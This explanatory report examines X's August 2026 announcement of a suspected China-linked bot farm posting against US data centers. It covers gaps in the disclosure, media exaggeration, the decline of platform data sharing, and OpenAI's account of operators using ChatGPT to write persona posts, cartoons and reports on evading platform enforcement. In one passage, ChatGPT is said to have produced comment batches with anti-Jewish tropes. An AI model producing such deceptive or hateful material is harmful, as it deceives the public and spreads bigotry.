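# X's August 2026 report of a China-linked bot farm posting against US data centers

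## Background: the data center dispute and fake-account networks

On 27 August 2026 the social media company X announced that its Safety team had identified a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected inauthentic Chinese accounts. X said 200 of these accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy, using text and AI-generated cartoons that blamed AI data centers for higher household electricity bills and a strained power grid. The announcement came on a Thursday night, Axios reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, during an American dispute over where to build data centers and who should pay for their power.

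### What a data center is and why it uses so much power

A data center is a large building that holds the servers, storage drives and network equipment behind websites, cloud services and, increasingly, AI. Data centers have existed for decades, but the newer ones are much larger. Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, attributes the recent growth in demand to generative AI, along with cryptocurrency and cloud storage. The biggest sites are called "hyperscale", a term the Rockefeller Institute, a public policy institute in New York State, applies to data centers with at least 5,000 servers. Many cover more than a million square feet, according to Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to stop or slow construction. In May 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported about 3,000 data centers operating in the United States and some 700 more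 under construction.

The chips use most of the electricity. An AI model learns from data, and later answers questions, by doing enormous numbers of multiplications on specialized processors. Each processor can draw about as much power as a microwave oven and may run day and night. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the operator uses more electricity, and often water, for cooling.

New York's new restrictions start at 50 megawatts. An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average over the year, so a 50-megawatt site at full load uses about as much electricity as 40,000 homes. Amazon is backing a gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, to power a single campus. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plant's permits allow up to 7.65 gigawatts, about 150 times New York's threshold.

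### How the opposition had grown by August 2026

In *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back* (2026), Gibbs lists investment, jobs, tax revenue and competition with China among supporters' reasons for welcoming data centers. Opponents object to the electricity demand, cooling water use, noise, air pollution and loss of land near homes and farms. They also complain about secrecy. Volcovici and Baertlein reported in *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (2026) that some local officials signed non-disclosure agreements with developers and approved projects over residents' objections.

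Towns and counties acted first, mostly through moratoriums, which temporarily stop permits or construction. In April 2026, one tracker showed 69 jurisdictions with a moratorium in force, according to Deseret News. By 30 June, Chang (2026) had reported in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that there had been more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026. On 10 August, Stan relayed a count by The Information, a technology news site, of more than 500 jurisdictions that had banned or restricted new data centers. Local governments passed over 150 bans in July alone.

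Other counts are far lower. S&P Global cites a 29 July report in which the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified only 54 local moratoriums. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or a permanent ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). That list is surely incomplete, because Route Fifty also mentions a Georgia Tech tracker with almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. But the largest totals cover many kinds of restrictions, and the League found only three permanent bans. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes most local moratoriums as pauses that give officials time to write development standards. The figure of 500 is best read as the number of places that had restricted data centers in some way.

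It is harder to say how much construction all this prevented. *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, against 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. Heatmap News, whose figures Stan also cites, counted more than 50 cancelled data centers in 2026 by early August, more than twice the pace of 2025. Both may be right, since a developer can give up on a site because of a hostile council or the lack of a grid connection, even with no ban in force.

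Over the summer, states also moved to restrict data centers. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, signed the first statewide moratorium, which stops permits for facilities of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, as Jackson and Bernard explain in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, then told state agencies to halt approvals until they had audited the projects' demand for power and water. His directive had no end date and was not based on a new law. The Washington Post counted at least 375 state bills on data centers by shortly after midyear, more than in the three previous years combined, according to a summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How The Data Center Backlash Is Growing In U.S. Statehouses* (2026). President Donald Trump, by contrast, issued orders to speed up construction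 and publicly advised mayors and governors to welcome it.

The first coordinated national protest took place on 18 July. Volcovici and Baertlein reported that organizers planned rallies in at least 125 places, with the most in Texas (16) and Georgia (11). Amy Kremer, who comes from the conservative Tea Party movement, co-founded HumansFirst, the group that coordinated the protest. Ivan DelSol, whom the reporters describe as left-leaning, helped lead the rally in California's Imperial County. Protesters' demands differed. Kremer and some other organizers rejected moratoriums like New York's and asked instead for an open approval process, protection of local resources and a way to hold developers to their promises.

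Kremer also predicted that data centers would be a defining issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, and by late August some signs supported this. Law360's *Where Data Center Bans Are On The Ballot* counted about a dozen states where voters would decide local measures on data centers. Some local leaders had already faced recall elections for supporting a project. Alabama Daily News (2026) called the debate acute in Alabama, where the governorship and the entire legislature were up for election. X published its finding a little under ten weeks before election day.

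### The companies and the researchers

Most of the evidence about the Chinese accounts comes from two companies and two outside researchers. X, formerly Twitter, announced its finding through Global Government Affairs, its account for policy and government matters. In June, OpenAI investigators who look for misuse of the company's models, which include ChatGPT, described two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts, both likely in China, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) (PRC stands for People's Republic of China). One group, which OpenAI named Data Center Bandwagon, made posts against data centers. Both companies have a stake in the dispute, because OpenAI's products run in data centers, as do the AI businesses of Elon Musk, who owns X.

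Darren Linvill co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina, which tracks foreign influence campaigns online. He was skeptical even before X's report, saying in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report of 10 June, that the hub had not found much Chinese activity on this subject. Renée DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that published more than 70 analyses of fake-account networks and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024. She raises good questions about X's finding, though she also has grievances of her own, since she blames political pressure for the observatory's closure and faults X for no longer giving outside researchers its data.

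### The vocabulary of fake-account networks

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway a public debate that, unlike ordinary propaganda, hides who is behind it. *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, a Slashdot post, excerpts a New York Times report with an example of each. The propaganda came from a state-owned Chinese newspaper, which published a satellite image of a data center in Gainesville, Virginia, under its own name and warned in English about the dangers of AI. The influence operation used a comic strip that looked like the work of a Maryland news outlet. According to OpenAI, people in China made the strip with ChatGPT.

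An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it or why. For example, an account that claims to belong to a retired teacher in Ohio is inauthentic if a clerk in another country runs it, whether the clerk types each post or uses software to do it. A program that posts earthquake alerts under an honest label is a bot, but it is not inauthentic.

"Bot farm" is X's term for a large set of inauthentic accounts under common control. For example, a marketing firm might run 5,000 fake customer accounts that praise a phone one week and criticize a restaurant the next. Because the same accounts can serve different campaigns, a farm's size is a poor measure of any one campaign. Although "bot" suggests software, X did not say to what extent software ran the farm's 200,000 accounts.

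Attribution means judging where an operation comes from, who runs it, and for whom. A platform has technical evidence that outsiders lack, such as internet addresses, login patterns and device details. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta points out that this evidence may give a company confidence that a network operates from China without establishing who runs it or whether the Chinese government directs it. In October 2022, for instance, Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted the midterms, and its staff connected three of them to China and three to Iran, which is a weaker claim than connecting them to those countries' governments.

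Engagement means likes, replies, reposts and similar visible responses. Those six networks produced 705,864 tweets in total, and 592,333 of them (84 percent) received no likes.

Reach is the number of real people who saw a post. Engagement is a poor guide to it because many people read without reacting, and fake accounts can react to one another's posts. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced 165 bot accounts that spent a year amplifying the posts of ten others (DFRLab, *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories*, 2024). One of the ten received 1,938 reposts and quotes from the bots. To a passing reader, that would look like a following, even though no person need have read the posts before the bots shared them.

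None of these terms concerns whether a post is true. The nonexistent teacher in Ohio, for example, can post the correct score of last night's game. OpenAI found that the data center posts appeared on X alongside links to legitimate news stories about the cost of power. Operators have good reason to use a complaint that people already share, because they don't have to invent it and it is hard to rebut. DiResta describes this as the usual method, in which Russian trolls joined existing American arguments over race and policing. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's team, took the same view of the data center posts, telling reporters that "the debate existed already," according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

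X's announcement therefore leaves open whether the accounts were fake, who ran them, whether their posts were true, and whether they influenced anyone. These are separate questions, but press coverage often merged them. In the headline of its August article, Axios said China was "secretly fueling" American anger, which is a claim about influence, but X had published no evidence that the accounts influenced anyone. In the same article, Axios called the domestic opposition "very real".

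### Timeline

The posts were already months old when X described them. Linvill searched a Clemson archive of data from suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. The search found 90 posts, all from January, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Business Insider had reported the result first.

- **January 2026:** Inauthentic accounts post on X about data centers and electricity prices. Each posts two or three times before X suspends it.
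- **10 June:** OpenAI publishes its report on Data Center Bandwagon and the second group of banned accounts.
- **27 August:** X announces the bot farm and the 200 accounts. The copy of the post in Alabama Daily News bears the date 28 August, most likely because of a difference in time zones.
- **28 August:** Business Insider reports Linvill's check.

DiResta called it remarkable that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report and X's. The timing of the posts matters more for any claim that the accounts stirred up the opposition. The posts Linvill recovered date from January, months before hundreds of local restrictions, New York's moratorium and the national protest. However, he searched for only one hashtag, and the 200 accounts may have posted other things at other times.

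## What X disclosed and what it left out

X's entire disclosure was one seven-sentence post of about 120 words, with a few screenshots. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* appears to quote the text in full. X had published no list of the accounts, so Linvill had to search by hashtag.

### The post, claim by claim

X began by saying that its Safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts involved in influence operations". The word "suspected" could apply to "Chinese", to "inauthentic" or to both. X then said, without qualification, that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It used the word "Chinese" only once, to describe what the team set out to investigate, and did not mention the Chinese government. X surely meant readers to infer that the farm was Chinese, but it did not say so.

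X then turned to the 200 accounts, 0.1 percent of the farm, which it said were posting "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy policy. "Could manipulate" can be true of a post that nobody read. By calling the debate legitimate, X also accepted that people had real reasons to argue about data centers. It objected to how the accounts posted and did not call any of the posts false.

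X said some posts claimed that AI data centers were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid, while others carried AI-generated cartoons of data center operators. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* describes the operators in the examples as unscrupulous businessmen profiting while average families pay the bill. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) points out that at least two of the images had already appeared in OpenAI's June report.

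The accounts in the screenshots had American-sounding names. Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* lists Thomas Jackson, Patricia Robinson and Sandra Thompson among them. One example promoted an article about data centers from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a real local news site. Its owner and publisher, David Higgins II, told the Washington Free Beacon that the site had not paid for or authorized the promotion and did not know who ran the accounts.

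### What the Authenticity policy forbids

X ended by saying that it takes attempts to undermine the platform's integrity seriously and suspends accounts that violate its Authenticity policy. X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans several things that bot farm operators might do. Users may not invent identities to deceive people, for instance with stolen or AI-generated profile photos. They may not run several accounts that post nearly identical material or that boost the same posts and hashtags. Software may post only if it complies with X's rules for developers. Users may not trade accounts, likes or follows, and anyone X has suspended may not return under a new account.

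X allows some behavior that looks similar. Users don't have to show their real names, and one person may run up to ten accounts for different purposes. People may also coordinate openly for or against a cause. Members of a residents' group break no rule if they all post against a local data center on the same evening, each in their own words and from their own account.

X did not say which rule the 200 accounts had broken. Its policy has no separate rule about foreign governments. The rules on fake identities and coordination apply whether or not a post is true, so a single operator who used 200 accounts to make an accurate news article look popular would violate them. The policy also has a section on manipulated media, but it mainly covers material that someone passes off as authentic, and few people would mistake a cartoon for a photograph.

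X told California in its *California Terms of Service Report* that the Authenticity policy combined its existing guidelines on spam, impersonation and scams without changing their language. X did not write these rules with the data center dispute in mind.

### Whether X suspended the accounts

X did not explicitly say that it had suspended the 200 accounts or the full 200,000. The report's closing sentence describes X's general practice, and suspension is only one of the penalties in its policy. X can also lock an account until the user solves a puzzle or supplies a phone number, hide posts from search results and recommendations, or switch off some features. It permanently suspends accounts at first detection only for severe violations. A user with too many accounts may be allowed to choose one to keep.

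Axios wrote that it was "unclear" what action, if any, X would take, and X did not respond to its request for comment. Other outlets reported a takedown as fact. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* added in its headline that the farm had posted "to thousands of followers", although X had given no follower counts. SC Media, which referred readers to TechRadar for further coverage, reported that X had revealed it had suspended the whole network of roughly 200,000 accounts. Berrien wrote in the Daily Wire article *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* that X had "dismantled" the operation.

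These outlets may still be right about some of the accounts. The Next Web reported that Linvill found at least 59 of them in an archive of suspended accounts, and that he thinks X had probably suspended them before they could gain a following. Since their posts date from January, X would have removed these 59 about seven months before announcing them in August. X has not made clear what happened to the other 141 accounts or to the rest of the farm.

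### What X left out

Craig Hale, who wrote TechRadar's article, noticed several of the gaps despite the headline. The main omissions are these:

- **Account names.** The screenshots show some display names, but any number of users on X can call themselves Thomas Jackson. Without a list, outsiders cannot check whether the accounts were fake or whether X swept up real people by mistake.
- **Operators.** X did not say whether it suspected a government agency, a contractor, a spam business or someone else.
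- **Grounds for the link to China.** X published no technical evidence and did not say how confident it was.
- **Dates.** X did not say when the accounts had posted or when its staff had found them. Anyone who read the announcement in late August could easily have assumed that the campaign was under way at that moment.
- **Reach.** X gave no views, likes, reposts or follower counts for the accounts. It certainly had such figures, because it counts the views of posts. Its own announcement had 3.2 million when The Next Web looked.
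- **The other 199,800 accounts.** X did not say what they posted, or whether they posted at all.

X did not say what the farm's other accounts posted, and this omission matters most for understanding what it had found. DiResta asks whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign against data centers or one theme in a much larger spam operation. If the other accounts mostly advertised casinos, the farm would look like a commercial spam business that occasionally posted about American politics. If they attacked other American policies, it would look like a large political operation in which data centers were a minor subject. TechSpot suggests that the other accounts may have posted about tariffs and technology policy, because OpenAI had found such posts in June, but this is a guess.

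X may have had good reasons to withhold some of this. Operators study how platforms catch them, so explaining exactly how X recognized this farm would make the next one harder to find. OpenAI found that the users it banned had asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about keeping accounts alive by anticipating platform enforcement. A list of names could also harm a real user whom X had misidentified. But X could have published the total number of views, the months in which the accounts posted and a rough breakdown of their subjects without either risk.

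A few days after the announcement, The Next Web reported that X had still not said how widely the 200 accounts' posts had spread or what the farm's other accounts had posted.

### How the finding grew in the retelling

The most common mistake was confusing the two numbers. KSL's *The AI arms race could come down to a propaganda war* said in its key takeaways that X had identified 200,000 accounts "amplifying anti-AI data center arguments", which is a thousand times too many. A photo caption on the same page gave the right order of magnitude, "hundreds".

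Other outlets blurred the numbers without stating anything so plainly false. Townhall's headline for Bolt (2026), *X Uncovers a Massive Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Anti-Data Center Propaganda*, described the whole farm as massive and as having a single purpose. The Washington Free Beacon quoted X accurately in its article, but its subheading said X had warned that a "bot farm" of 200,000 accounts could "manipulate" the debate, when X had used the word "manipulate" only about the 200 accounts.

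Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who founded a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards, rejected X's figure of 200 accounts. "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000," he told Deseret News (2026). He may have meant that X had found only part of a larger effort. That is possible, because X found the 200 accounts in one farm on one platform, and the same operators may have had others elsewhere. But X's figure of 200,000 is not evidence of this, because X separated the 200 from the rest and did not suggest that the others had posted about data centers.

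News coverage also made the finding sound more certain. Fox Business gave both numbers correctly and kept the word "suspected" in its summary, but left that caution out of its headline, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). TechSpot reported in its headline that X said "China used" the accounts, but X had not made that claim about the Chinese state. In the Daily Wire, Berrien described "viral claims" and cartoons of "greedy pigs", but X had not said the posts went viral, and its text does not mention pigs.

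OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, made the strongest claim about the bot farm's influence. The entry, which is labeled as AI-generated, classifies the case as an incident because the harm is "realized, not just potential", but X had claimed only potential harm. It also calls the posts misinformation and treats automated posting as central to the case, though X had neither disputed the posts' accuracy nor said how much of the accounts' activity was automated. Such errors may last longer than a bad headline, since researchers use these databases to count incidents and may never read X's original post.

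X's wording was more careful than most of these versions, but it was still easy to misunderstand. The company began with a very large number, said nothing more about it, and then described in detail what 0.1 percent of the accounts had done. The disclosure would have been much harder to misread if X had first said that it found 200 accounts posting about data centers, then given the size of the farm with a sentence on its other activity.

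### How Twitter disclosed a similar network in 2019

Seven years earlier, X, then called Twitter, gave a very similar figure when it disclosed a Chinese network. Twitter's *Information operations directed at Hong Kong* (2019), a statement by its Safety team dated 19 August, covered 936 accounts that had tried to undermine the Hong Kong protest movement. It also mentioned "a larger, spammy network of approximately 200,000 accounts". The similar figure does not show that the 2026 farm is the same network, especially as Twitter had suspended every account in the earlier one.

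Twitter told the public much more about its 200,000 accounts than X did about the bot farm's accounts. Many of the 200,000 were new accounts the operators had created after Twitter's first suspensions, and Twitter removed them before they became very active. PBS reported that these accounts were automated and had amplified the 936 core accounts. It cited an official who said few had tweeted more than once. Readers could therefore see how the 200,000 accounts related to the 936.

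Twitter also gave some grounds for its attribution. The Chinese government blocks Twitter on the mainland, so many of the accounts had connected through VPNs, but some had connected directly from specific mainland internet addresses that were not blocked. Twitter said it had reliable evidence that the operation was "state-backed" but did not disclose all of it, so outsiders had to take the state's role partly on trust.

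The biggest difference is that Twitter published the data. Anyone could download the complete tweets and user information of the 936 accounts, though not of the 200,000. Sixteen days later, DFRLab's *Twitter's Hong Kong Archives* (2019) reported that the operation had used commercial bot accounts, which Twitter's statement had not mentioned. This detail helps show who does the work in such an operation, because a government that rents accounts from a spam business leaves different traces from one that builds its own. With a similar archive from X, researchers could look for signs of commercial bot accounts in the 2026 farm.

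Twitter later published more archives of this kind. The Australian think tank ASPI counted 28,991 accounts in four datasets that Twitter had attributed to a Chinese state-backed operation.

### The end of data sharing after 2022

By 2022 Twitter was sharing such data through the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, a group of outside researchers. Access was already narrower than with an archive that anyone could download. On 26 October, the day before Musk bought the company, Twitter gave the consortium its data on the six midterm networks.

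The old arrangement continued for a few days after the sale. On 1 November the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published an analysis that discussed the limits of Twitter's attribution. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, promoted it, and Musk reposted Roth's post. DiResta, who worked on the analysis, recalls getting thousands of messages from strangers who thought Musk had hired her and thanked her for keeping Twitter safe.

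Within months, DiResta writes, such cooperation had become "radioactive". Republican investigators in Congress and the "Twitter Files", articles based on internal company documents, presented contacts among platforms, researchers and government agencies as a conspiracy to censor Americans. In 2023 X also ended the free access that academics had used to collect posts in bulk. By early 2024, according to a Washington Post report she cites, X had largely withdrawn from the arrangements through which technology companies warned each other about influence networks. Her team at Stanford then found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified as part of such networks, including 81 linked to China.

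The public record supports DiResta's main point about access, though she has her grievances. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms. One of the three grounds was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The Commission said that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public posts with software, and that its application process put needless obstacles in their way.

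Better compliance with that ruling would probably not have helped much here. The European right of access covers research into risks within the European Union, and these posts were about American electricity bills. And once X suspends an account, its posts are no longer public. Linvill could examine some of the suspended accounts' posts only because Clemson had kept copies.

### The disagreement between DiResta and Rogers

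Sarah Rogers, the State Department's Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy, called X's announcement "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure as a preferred propaganda response" and added, "Good." Counterspeech means answering objectionable speech with more speech instead of removing it. On this view, telling people about a foreign campaign lets them judge the posts for themselves, which they can't do if the platform quietly deletes the posts.

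DiResta agrees that X was right to expose and remove the network. She thinks a network without an audience is still worth disrupting before its accounts gain credibility. But she disputes that any of this was a shift. Twitter and the Stanford Internet Observatory had exposed foreign networks for years, in far more detail. She also denies that X engaged in counterspeech, since it did not answer the posts' claims. She says platforms used to answer such claims with fact-checks and labels that linked to further information, until critics called those censorship too.

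DiResta and Rogers were already in a dispute. In the same week as her article, DiResta had accused Rogers of leaking misleading excerpts from the files of the Global Engagement Center, a now-closed State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. Rogers presented the files as proof that the center had been heavily involved in censorship by proxy during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, which DiResta helped run. According to DiResta, the full documents show that the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and that none contained a request for censorship. The partnership thought nine were worth passing to a platform.

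That quarrel gives DiResta a motive to find fault with Rogers, but her argument about X does not depend on it. Twitter's 2019 statement is enough to show that exposure was not new. Rogers would have a better case if X had left the accounts up, labeled to show who was behind them. Instead, X seems to have removed the posts in January, at least for the accounts Linvill found, and told the public in August, when almost no one outside the company could still see them.

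## How the posts were made with ChatGPT

X did not explain how the accounts produced their posts. OpenAI could explain this for some of them, because the operators had typed their requests into ChatGPT. They did the data center work between roughly late 2025 and early 2026, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI says a suspected China-linked influence operation tried to sway the debate* (2026). OpenAI paraphrased the prompts instead of publishing them, and it did not say how many ChatGPT accounts it had banned or how many posts they had produced.

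### From a prompt in Chinese to a post on X

OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from China, so the operators connected through VPNs (virtual private networks), which hide a user's country by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and repeatedly asked for answers in English as well as Chinese. OpenAI believes the operators worked for a private technology company whose clients included Chinese provincial governments.

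Ben Nimmo told reporters that the operators tried to latch on to news coverage of data centers and then used ChatGPT to write critical posts. They asked for short comments in English and told ChatGPT to argue that peak demand for electricity was driving up prices, that the new demand came from data centers and AI, and that ordinary households would end up paying.

To make pictures, the operators sometimes asked ChatGPT to draw a comic strip and sometimes gave it a generic picture to add text to. Asia Business Daily's *"Data Centers, Trump Tariff Criticism"... Evidence Emerges of China Using ChatGPT* paraphrases one such caption, in which the operators told readers that the AI industry was booming while ordinary people bore the cost.

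Accounts posing as Americans then posted the material on X with hashtags, including #datacenters, #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess, and links to real news stories about power prices and data center demand. The Next Web reported that most of the posts Linvill recovered were little more than links, while others carried cartoons. ChatGPT may therefore have written only a sentence or two, or nothing, for many of the posts.

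Some of the hashtags were poor choices. #datacentersuccess sounds like praise for the industry, and few Americans angry about a power bill would search for #capacityauction. Nobody who knew the American debate well seems to have checked the posts before they went out. OpenAI did not say whether the operators or ChatGPT came up with the hashtags.

### How an auction story became a cartoon

OpenAI's main example is about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available at future times of peak demand. The people behind the posts asked ChatGPT for comic strips about auction prices and drew on an article from what OpenAI calls a "legitimate regional paper".

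OpenAI did not name the paper, but it was probably the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. One of the accounts in X's screenshots had promoted an article from the site. The site's *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* came out on 29 December 2025. It covers the latest auction held by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. The posts Linvill found date from January 2026, and several link to local coverage of the same auction.

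In that auction, PJM bought capacity for the year beginning in June 2027. The price hit the cap federal regulators had approved, $333.44 per megawatt per day, 1.3 percent more than in the previous auction. Even at that price, PJM fell 6,623 megawatts short of what it needed for reliable service. Its forecast of peak demand had grown by about 5,250 megawatts since the previous auction, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of that increase.

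The Chronicle's article includes many such figures and gives several views of the cause. A PJM executive said that demand from data centers "continues to far outstrip new supply". Power producers complained of slow permits, and a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania blamed policies that had closed power plants too early. According to the article, higher auction prices typically raise the rates households pay, but the exact effect depends on each utility's rates and on state oversight.

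The operators used only one argument from all this. They told ChatGPT that data centers raised peak demand, that higher peak demand raised capacity prices, and that households paid for the increase. The PJM executive might well have agreed with the first two steps. But the instructions, as OpenAI describes them, left out the closed power plants, the slow permits and the uncertainty about bills.

The comic strip simplified the story further and added a villain. It showed a cigar-smoking tycoon clutching bags of cash, according to the New York Times report on Slashdot, and blamed data centers for soaring electricity bills. The operators made it look as if a Maryland news outlet had published it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) describes other cartoons in which executives and robots carry off bags of money while "ordinary people" bear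 the costs.

An account on X then posted the picture with a short comment, a few hashtags and a link to a real news story. This was a sensible way to build trust, because the cartoon gained credibility from seeming to come from a local paper, and a reader who followed the link would find an article by a real reporter.

David Higgins II, the Chronicle's owner and publisher, also wrote the auction article. He disowned the promotion in comments to the Washington Free Beacon, adding that the site could not control how other people shared its articles. He was referring to accounts that had promoted the Chronicle's article, and he did not mention a cartoon in the site's name. Neither OpenAI nor Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), which also describes the comic strip, names the outlet the strip imitated. The Chronicle is the obvious candidate, but it could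 be another Maryland outlet.

### The group's other work

The same group also targeted Chinese people living abroad, including Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li". The operators asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about him and for short comments insulting him, intended for his team's X account. OpenAI reports that its models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li. The group also tried to harass several other Chinese political commentators, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi.

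A model can often recognize a personal attack from the request alone, but a request for two sentences about electricity prices is much harder to recognize as deceptive, because a homeowner in Maryland might ask for the same thing. The data center posts misled readers mainly about who was writing them. OpenAI reported no refusals for these posts, and it stopped the group by banning its accounts.

In another scheme, the operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. They had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. The operators wanted a real person with an audience to criticize the United States, which might have worked better than posting the criticism from accounts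 that nobody followed.

Much of the group's remaining use of ChatGPT was office work. The operators asked it for code to automate logins and manage their activity on several platforms. They also used it to pull usernames out of text, add or remove links and format data for spreadsheets. These tasks aren't specific to propaganda, and a small marketing agency might use ChatGPT for many of them.

ChatGPT wrote and polished work reports for the operators. These reports discussed avoiding detection by the platforms and set out the group's aims, which included attracting readers with good-looking content. One report on Facebook proposed combining ordinary posts with paid advertising while testing different topics and audiences.

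OpenAI may have overestimated the operation when it took the Facebook report as a sign of greater sophistication. People tend to write work reports to impress a manager or a client, so a report is better evidence of what a group wanted to do than of what it could do. The reports set a goal of lasting, credible accounts, but the data center accounts that Linvill traced on X made only two or three posts each before X suspended them.

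### Tech and Tariffs

The second group that OpenAI banned, Tech and Tariffs, also used VPNs and wrote its prompts in Simplified Chinese. One user called the group's social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI could not establish which organization the group belonged to.

Its English posts were mostly short comments and cartoons about the technological rivalry between the United States and China. Axios describes one cartoon in which Trump swings a mallet labeled "Tech Dominance" at a wall labeled "Global Future". *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, describes another in which Trump saws apart the ladder he is standing on. The operators told ChatGPT to depict only Trump and to leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping.

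The group covered more than its name suggests. It asked for posts in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. It also produced large batches of Chinese comments on other subjects, some of which attacked Israel and repeated anti-Jewish tropes. OpenAI mentioned no refusal in that case, although its models had refused to insult Li. When the group asked for the design of a system to monitor online posts, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but none on collecting it.

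OpenAI connected Tech and Tariffs to another set of accounts on X. Beginning in late 2025, these accounts claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says these claims were entirely false. None of the accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI made the connection from their behavior on X. They repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts and amplified them. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours, and every account that quoted it appeared to be fake.

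The two sets are therefore probably linked, but the same people may not have written for both, since one supplier of fake accounts could have served two customers.

OpenAI compared the false claims to a 2022 campaign by Spamouflage, researchers' name for a long-running, China-linked network of fake accounts. That campaign attacked Lynas Rare Earths over its plans for a processing plant in Texas. OpenAI argued that in both cases fake accounts targeted a private company in an industry that China's government had made a priority. The comparison is reasonable, but it flatters OpenAI, which was the target of the false claims. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with OpenAI's research and that it opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China".

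### What AI changed

In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would bring more people into influence operations and make the campaigns larger, cheaper to run and more persuasive. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) compared such expectations with operations that researchers had documented by then. The report, written for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found that AI had made the operations faster and larger, but that most of the content was still poor and few real people engaged with it.

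Fluent English is probably the clearest gain for the Chinese operators, who can now write a prompt in Chinese and get a clean English comment in seconds. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe how Spamouflage used AI to create American personas, often with scripts still full of grammatical errors. AI has also made pictures easy to produce, and the group behind the Maryland comic strip needed neither an illustrator nor a designer.

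AI also lets people produce far more material, but the data center campaign hardly took advantage of this. Linvill found 90 posts, though there may have been more, and one person with decent English could have written those 90 in a day or two. Tech and Tariffs made fuller use of the technology, since its operators often asked for comments in bulk.

Alethea, which sells services for tracking online threats, sees volume as the main danger. It counts the Maryland comic strip as part of a flood of AI-generated content that arrives faster than companies' communications staff can respond. A few dozen short-lived accounts are a weak example of this. Alethea's better example is a set of anonymous Facebook groups, with names such as "Life in Oklahoma", that people in Bangladesh ran and filled with AI-generated images attacking data centers.

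The operators did not gain an audience by using AI. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that other Chinese operations had the same trouble. Falsos Amigos, a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts very likely based in China, used AI to summarize and translate articles from Chinese state television. Some of its images still carried the broadcaster's logo, which revealed the articles' source. Sneer Review, which OpenAI exposed in June 2025, used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them. Its accounts could seem to be having a conversation, but hardly anyone else joined in.

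Shadow Play may be an exception. This network of at least 30 YouTube channels published more than 4,500 videos with AI-generated voices, mostly about China's supposed superiority over the United States. It drew 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still count it as a failure because the videos attracted few comments that seemed genuine. This is a harsh test, since many people watch videos without commenting. But operators can buy views as well as comments, so the true audience is hard to know.

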